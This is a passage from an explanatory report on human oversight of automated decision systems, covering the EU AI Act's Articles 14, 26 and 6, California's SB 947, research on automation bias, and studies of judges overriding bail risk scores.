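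Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a dismissal that a manager genuinely reviews falls outside it. In California, the manager's involvement avoids the ban on relying solely on software, but the employer still has duties if the dismissal was based primarily on the software's output. The Act also says what the reviewer should examine. Law firms list managers' evaluations, personnel records, the worker's work product, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use software output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

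This is more demanding than asking whether a reviewer had authority and competence, because it requires evidence about the worker. But that evidence may come from the same source as the output. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. If a supervisor checked a worker's low rate against earlier rates recorded by the same scanner, they might match even if the scanner was faulty. By interviewing the worker, the supervisor might learn that they had spent the afternoon helping a colleague or waiting for a conveyor belt to be repaired.

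An employer can also try to stay below the new threshold by combining a productivity score with a manager's evaluation and saying that it relied primarily on neither. If the manager read the score before writing the evaluation, the two are not really separate, so an investigator would need to know which came first. "Primarily" makes the exemption harder to obtain than "solely" does, but it raises the harder question of how much each piece of evidence counted.

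Workers will have limited means of raising that question. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used in decisions about them. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", and SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has used a system against someone. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and the worker can then ask for a description of the data. An employer that decides it did not rely primarily on the system does not have to send the notice. Workers cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to bring a case. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

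## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act ask of human overseers?

The duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, depend mainly on what a system is for. Adding a human reviewer does not remove them, whereas an employer in California can shed some duties by giving a manager a bigger part in a dismissal. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding on public benefits, selecting job applicants, examining asylum applications and predicting whether someone will reoffend. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

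The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A welfare office that buys a tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

Only an "AI system", meaning software that infers from its input how to generate an output, can be high-risk. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that SCHUFA's credit scoring meets this definition. OxRec, which only adds up weighted answers, may not meet it either. A simple formula may therefore fall outside Article 14, even though it can influence an official as much as a complicated model does.

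### What overseers must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 2 singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

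Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act does not give human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although earlier EU policy documents did. They conclude that the Act only partly supports three other purposes: correcting bias, making somebody answerable, and bringing empathy into decisions. Paragraph 2 justifies oversight by the harm it prevents, so it also gives little support to the strong version of the dignity argument, in which a human decision shows respect whatever its quality.

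Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the software, for example with a screen that withholds the recommendation until the official has entered a provisional view. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on every refused benefit. Either approach may be used alone.

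Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", including understanding its capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies and malfunctions. Monitoring mattered most in the OxRec failure. Someone who compared thousands of scores with actual reoffending would have been far better placed than a probation officer to notice the swapped formulas. Article 14 does not specify which of them should be the overseer.

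Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations to the person making the decision. They must be able to interpret the output correctly. An officer using OxRec would need to know, for instance, that the "high" band starts lower for violent offences.

In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or stop the system "in a safe state". A safe state is easier to define for a factory robot than for a benefits system. A welfare office can protect claimants by halting automated fraud accusations, but halting payments may leave them without money for rent.

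None of these provisions requires anyone to approve each decision. A deployer could let software decide thousands of cases while a small team monitors it, if the GDPR and other laws allow that. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a deployer can comply with Article 14 and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The Court in SCHUFA looked at how strongly a score determined the outcome, whereas Article 14 concerns how the provider designed the system.

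### Two people for a face match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing faces, gait or other bodily data with a database. A passport gate that only compares travellers with the photographs in their own passports is not such a system. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

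Suppose each of the two reviewers wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. But they would be comparing the same images, which the software had already found similar, so they would probably share many mistakes. The share of false matches confirmed by both would therefore be between one in 25 and one in five, and closer to one in five if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer.

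The double-check requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the double check where people need it most. Police who use such a system to search recorded material for a suspect still need authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the output, but a single officer's confirmation might satisfy that condition.

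### What the deployer must provide

The rules on police searches come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties. Every deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with Wagner's criteria for recognising quasi-automation, but Wagner also asks whether reviewers have enough time. Article 26 does not mention time, though "support" might include it. If the provider's instructions do not cover time either, an agency could assign 200 files a day to a trained official with full authority and argue that it had complied, because deployers remain free to organise their own resources.

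Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people that they are subject to the system, even if it only assists a human decision. This would help someone like a migrant assessed with IPIC in Britain.

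The Act also originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, a duty separate from Article 14. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for systems that are not high-risk.

### Leaving the high-risk class

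The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Under Article 6(3), a provider can use the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, prepares for an assessment, or detects patterns in past decisions. The provider cannot use it if the system profiles people, meaning it evaluates things like their reliability or likely behaviour from personal data. An AI tool that predicts reoffending is therefore always high-risk.

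Human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". How people use the output matters only as evidence of the system's task. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for may be performing a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks the applicants is not, even if a teacher reads every file. Similarly, a tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legislation may count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome does not. The US Department of Homeland Security's argument that it did not fully rely on its tools' outputs would not exempt a recommendation tool under this reading.

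The condition about patterns in past decisions gives human review a larger role. The system may compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones, but it must not replace or influence the completed assessment "without proper human review". The Act gives the example of software that detects inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The European Commission wants the review to be meaningful and comprehensive, and to cover the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the software's result.

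Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on software even when it is only meant to support them. Once a provider has used the exception, Article 14's provision on automation bias no longer applies. The draft guidelines partly answer this objection by describing proper review, but they do not explain how anyone would verify that it happened. The software's selection of decisions for review is also biased. If most teachers at a school mark harshly, the software will flag the generous one, and a reviewer who defers to it will make that teacher's grades harsher too.

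Providers decide whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can demand the documents and penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor that advises on compliance, the Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

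### A later start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. This regulation is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR.

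If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, Article 14 applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A welfare office that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. A private bank could use an unchanged tool indefinitely without coming under Article 14, and the provider could sell further copies of the same model.

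The delay happened mainly because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies. Laux and Ruschemeier noted in July 2025 that providers had no standard yet for making overseers aware of automation bias. A year later, the European Parliament and Council cited late standards as a reason for postponement. Corrêa and colleagues mention a separate international project, ISO/IEC 42105, which would give organisations guidance on human oversight. The European Commission promises guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, in addition to those on classification.

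### Can anyone prove automation bias?

Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for naming only this one. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software that is more accurate than they are. During the drafting, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop could not serve as a corrective in every case, but the final recitals leave that warning out.

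A more practical problem is that Article 14 makes only providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, staffing and much of the training, which also affect how people use the output. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

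Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning in the manual. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, they think providers must find out whether their measures work. Otherwise a provider would have done its duty even if officials routinely ignored the warning. Even an official who took the warning seriously would still not know which outputs were wrong.

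Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a mental state. Investigators could treat automation bias as evidence that a provider had failed to make overseers aware of it, but one bad decision cannot establish the bias, because the official might have made the same mistake without the software. Researchers normally detect automation bias in experiments with many decisions, and recreating an agency's working conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions and check the logs for suspiciously quick approvals.

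Experts also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider treats selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a company has ten male and ten female applicants and invites four men and three women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide that such a small difference does not show unfairness, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. An expert therefore could not infer from the numbers alone that the overseer had deferred to the software.

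These difficulties are greatest for an individual who challenges one decision. The logs may show only when someone clicked "approve", and the deployer may delete them after six months unless another rule or the system's purpose requires longer retention. A regulator can also inspect the interface and the training materials, ask how the provider tested them, and look for patterns across thousands of cases without proving what any official was thinking.

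A provider that fears penalties for automation bias could go too far and design its system to encourage doubt about every output. Needless overrides would then harm deployers, as well as applicants whose correct approvals officials reversed.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses more than automation bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight but does not offer a legal interpretation. Two of these, both about the technology, are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand control to a human when something unusual happens. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it could not alert the driver to it, and the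 crash was fatal.

Seven more assumptions concern how people and software work together. Organisations assume that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, and that people combined with software do better than either alone. They also assume that operators have the authority and the means to disagree, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The remaining three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are capable of doing it, and intend to protect the people affected.

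Articles 14 and 26 address some of these assumptions by requiring an override function and overseers with training and authority. But overseers may not be free to use their formal authority. Polish job advisers were formally allowed to override a profiling tool, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

The operators' intentions are harder to regulate. A loan officer may understand the software and still accept an unfair refusal because it suits the bank. The EDPS cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. Employees also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training them to notice automation bias would not remove that motive.

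Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is making the decisions and to organise oversight accordingly. Britain's rules instead give organisations a reason to presume that their staff's involvement is meaningful.

### One duty among several

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 was never supposed to make a bad system safe. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Many public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Paragraph 2 of Article 14 supports this reply, since it directs overseers particularly to the risks that remain despite the other requirements. The EDPS wants oversight to "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. Many of the policies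 that Green criticised relied much more heavily on the reviewer than the Act does.

The reply works well for a failure like OxRec's. If the Act had applied to the tool, its provider would have had to test its accuracy and document the formulas. Separate tests on suspects and prisoners would have had a good chance of exposing the swap. Article 14 does not need to cover errors that providers can catch earlier under another requirement.

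But the other requirements depend heavily on providers checking their own work. For Annex III uses outside biometrics, the Act generally lets providers assess their own compliance before they sell a system, although authorities can investigate later. A provider that wrongly uses the Article 6(3) exception avoids the accuracy, data and risk-management requirements as well as Article 14, so those requirements cannot make up for a reviewer who defers to the software.

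Even if providers meet the other requirements, overseers still have an awkward task. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task". Careless overrides of accurate software can also add more errors than they correct. If the software errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to reduce errors overall.

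Someone who monitors the whole system can suspend a faulty tool without identifying every wrong decision. Article 14 allows both this kind of oversight and the review of individual decisions, but it does not expressly require providers or deployers to measure whether either reduces errors.

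## Why do reviewers miss the errors they are meant to catch?

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, but reviewers also fail to correct wrong outputs for other reasons. A reviewer may agree with an output because it fits a prejudice, or may have less information about the case than the software uses. Others see the mistake but decide that correcting it is not worth the risk. Training about bias might help with some of these problems, but it doesn't give an official with 400 files to clear by evening more time to check each one.

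### Omission and commission

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong output even though other information in front of them contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to the gauges or the map. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

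On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the right answer. Yet they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid improved overall performance but made students much worse at handling its failures, which human oversight mandates are meant to catch.

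In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unflagged events. This gives some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, though the trained students still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. The result for second crew members may not apply to the Act's double check of face matches, because they also had multiplication problems to do and did not have to confirm anything separately.

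Professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

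That comparison does not show how the radiologists would have read the same mammograms without any suggestion, so it probably exaggerates the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. Wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than no advice.

A reviewer who follows a wrong output may still have checked it. They may read the information that contradicts it and discount it, or look at that information without taking it in. A log showing that an official opened every document in a file therefore doesn't rule out automation bias.

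### Soldiers and aircraft

A more recent experiment found much less automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to view each aircraft and answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

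In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that people followed was higher. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

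Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was about what guessing would produce, so they had good reason to take advice.

The cadets in this experiment also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas Skitka's students received the aid's instructions while working. An official who opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top is more like the students. Asking officials to record a provisional view first would make their situation more like the cadets', although we cannot tell from the cadets' low error rate how much the order contributed.

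Neither the cadets nor the matched public switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so some apparent deference to machines may be a general tendency to defer to advice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested that distinction directly. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not give the algorithm's prediction more weight than the expert's, so the study found no evidence of automation bias. This test is stricter than Skitka's because people who wrongly followed both sources equally often would not count as biased towards automation.

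In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes is called selective adherence. When they repeated the work with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suspected that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence by ethnicity is therefore mixed.

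In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system also trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This helps when the software is wrong and the officer's intuition is right. But if an agency bought the software to correct officers' biases, the officers will tend to reject the recommendations that would correct them.

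Selective adherence can leave errors more unequally distributed even when review reduces their number. Suppose fraud software wrongly accuses 50 claimants from a minority and 50 others. Officials who suspect the minority claimants of cheating clear 10 of them and 30 of the others. Review has removed 40 of the 100 errors, and the officials' override record looks conscientious. But two-thirds of the people still wrongly accused are from the minority, up from half.

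### Checking a system that is better than you

Bainbridge called it one of the ironies of automation that people are asked to check a machine that outperforms them. Her objection does not depend on any bias. Staff who only check the machine also get less practice at making the decisions themselves, so they may become worse at judging the machine's decisions.

Staff may also stop trying. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who can either accept the system's answer or spend time and effort working out the right one. The reviewer checks a case only if the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the effort of checking. If that effort is a tenth as bad as a mistake, for instance, a reviewer who thinks the system has a 20% chance of being wrong will check, and one who thinks it has a 5% chance will accept the answer. When the software is more accurate, reviewers accept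 more of its answers without checking, including some that are wrong. In the model, this can make the decisions that reviewer and software reach together worse than they would be with less accurate software.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They decided only whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no help, while others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback and earned a bonus for accuracy.

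Recruiters agreed with an AI that was 85% accurate in 74% of decisions, and with one that was 75% accurate in 53%. Those with the less accurate AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the more accurate one spent about 19, roughly the same as recruiters without AI. This is good evidence that people review more carefully when they trust a system less.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a score that took their confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Both groups made the right decision about 75% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

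"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of what the recruiters with the better AI did. If they had accepted every recommendation without reading any applications, they would have been right about 85% of the time. Instead, they disagreed with the AI in 26% of decisions, so even if they caught all its mistakes, they overrode a correct recommendation in at least 11% of decisions. Recruiters whose AI was right more than 99% of the time, and who had been told so, still rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

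Bainbridge's irony explains this better than inattention does. Recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time, so those with AI were checking a system that was better at the task than they were. In the model, a reviewer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but these recruiters often would not have. That fits Green's view that people usually override software in the wrong cases. More effort is most likely to help a reviewer who has information that the software lacks, as a food inspector does after visiting the kitchen.

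### Explanations

An explanation might help the reviewer tell good outputs from bad ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that doctors could use an explanation to understand and verify the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis. A language model can write this explanation in ordinary prose, which older risk scores could not do.

Explanations have had disappointing results so far. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the mock system's recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Fluent, assured prose from a language model could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern, but the studies it covers had not directly tested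 it.

An explanation could backfire if the reviewer uses the same flawed method as the software. Michigan's fraud software could have displayed an accurate explanation of its calculation, that a claimant's average wages showed work in the weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who averaged wages the same way would have thought it a good reason.

Explanations probably help most when they make an output easier to check. People defer more to AI when its output is hard to check independently. If the software names the employer and the week in question, an investigator can phone the employer to check. A list of the factors that contributed most to a risk score doesn't tell the investigator whom to contact.

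### Safer to agree

A reviewer who spots an error still has to be willing to act on it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, where a change in the law made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it.

Pretrial officers in Kentucky phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge set bail within minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

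The threshold for high risk was 14 points. Albright compared defendants just below it, who now received the lenient recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, and subtracted the gap that existed before the law changed. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The estimate is a range because some judges had probably not consulted the risk rating until the law required them to. Since 16% of defendants just above the threshold received lenient bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

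Albright tested whether judges were learning something from the recommendation by looking at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. These people were obviously low risk, so judges could learn nothing new about them from the recommendation. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like the judge's mistake, unless the judge can say that the state recommended release. The data fit this account, but Albright did not measure that fear. The judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid the small trouble of giving a reason.

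Before the law, judges set lenient bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, so judges still rejected roughly half of the recommendations and were certainly not rubber-stamping them. These figures don't show whether the judges rejected the right ones. The study shows that a recommendation can change an official's decision without giving the official any information about the case.

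An official reviewing an accusation of benefit fraud has an incentive to agree with the software. If the official clears a claimant who turns out to be guilty, the file shows that they overrode a warning. If they confirm a false accusation, the claimant suffers most of the harm and the official can blame the software.

The evidence is divided on whether making reviewers answer for their work helps them catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.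 A reviewer's sincere account of what they checked may be wrong for the same reason.

### Sixty-three seconds

Reviewers also need time. An official who has to clear 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each if they take no breaks. That is longer than the recruiters took, but the recruiters had a few facts about each applicant and one question to answer. A benefits file may contain payslips, medical letters and years of correspondence.

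Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of those 400 cases and a proper check takes ten minutes. The official could check 42 cases in a day if they approved the other 358 unread. If they chose the 42 at random, they would come across about two of the 20 errors. Even perfect judgement could not raise that number much unless something in the files showed which cases to check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure may also make people rely more on the software in the cases they do read.

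Police officers using live facial recognition have to judge a match before the person walks away. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials in 2018 and 2019. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers looked at each match before deciding whether to stop the person. Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly matched.

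The officers rejected 16 matches, so their review probably kept some innocent people from being stopped. But nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong people, even though an officer had compared the faces. Fussey and Murray thought the way the police organised the trials created a presumption in favour of intervening. The numbers are small, and the technology has changed since.

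These officers at least found out quickly when they were wrong, because they could ask the person to identify themselves. An official who confirms a false fraud accusation may hear nothing more unless the claimant appeals, and a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court. Without such feedback, reviewers can repeat the same mistake for years with no reason to think they are bad at catching errors.

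## When judges override a risk score, do they correct it or make it worse?

Suppose software decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer then checks every case, fixes 30% of the errors and overturns only 4% of the correct outputs. The reviewer removes 150 errors (30% of 500) but adds 380 (4% of 9,500). The agency ends up with 730 errors, 230 more than if it had accepted every output without review.

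When software errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer reduces errors only by being more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This reviewer overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 4% of correct ones, which makes an override only 7.5 times as likely when the output is wrong. To break even, the reviewer would have to override 76% of wrong outputs without overriding more correct ones, or cut overrides of correct outputs to about 1.6% while still catching 30% of the errors.

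This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, a judge who replaces one wrongful detention with two wrongful releases adds an error but reduces the harm.

### What agreement rates show

The reviewer in the example overrode 530 outputs and agreed with the other 94.7%. A far better reviewer could have the same agreement rate by fixing 450 errors and spoiling 80 correct outputs, which would leave only 130 errors. Reversing 530 outputs at random would also produce that rate, but it would fix about 27 errors, spoil about 503 correct outputs and leave about 977 errors.

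A reviewer and the software may reach the same answer independently, so a high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations of a risk tool. The two matched about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen the recommendation and about 75% of the time when the judge had. An auditor who had only the 75% figure might think that the judge usually deferred to the tool, when most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

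Judges can also disagree with a tool often without checking it carefully. Under the Kentucky law that Albright studied, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others granted it to almost none. The median judge rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Given how much the judges differed, it is unlikely that all of them were identifying the tool's mistakes. They probably disagreed about how lenient to be.

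### The missing outcomes

To tell whether a judge's overrides reduce errors, researchers need to know which risk scores were wrong. In bail cases they can find this out only for defendants who were released, because nobody sees what those who were detained would have done.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved. Bail researchers can likewise check a judge's lenient overrides, but not the harsh ones.

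A judge may jail a defendant because of something the risk score ignores, such as a threat to a witness. Jailed defendants may therefore be riskier than released defendants with the same score, so researchers can't safely assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States whose bail court ran day and night, with judges on rotating shifts. Among people arrested at about the same time, chance largely determined who got which judge, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, including many people a stricter judge would have jailed. The behaviour of the people they released therefore gives a good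 idea of how the stricter judge's jailed defendants would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or got rearrested, which they call misconduct. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate what would have happened if the software had released everyone below a given score and nobody above it.

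### Sixty-two judges

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation. The software recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for rearrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

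A judge might override the software because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they prefer to release more or fewer people overall. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the software but ranks defendants in the same order does exactly as well as the software on this test.

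About 90% of judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. For 69% of judges, the results were no better than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

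The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results, because the margin of error around the 69% runs from roughly 41% to 97%. Surprisingly, the 83% of defendants whom the judges released had a higher rate of misconduct, 15.9%, than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If both figures are right, the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 170 and prevented only about 15 cases of misconduct. But the 14.7% could be off by about two points either way, and an error that size could reverse the comparison.

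The judges who outperformed the software did not override it significantly more or less often than the other judges, and they overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. A court therefore could not have identified the better judges by ranking them on how often they agreed with the software.

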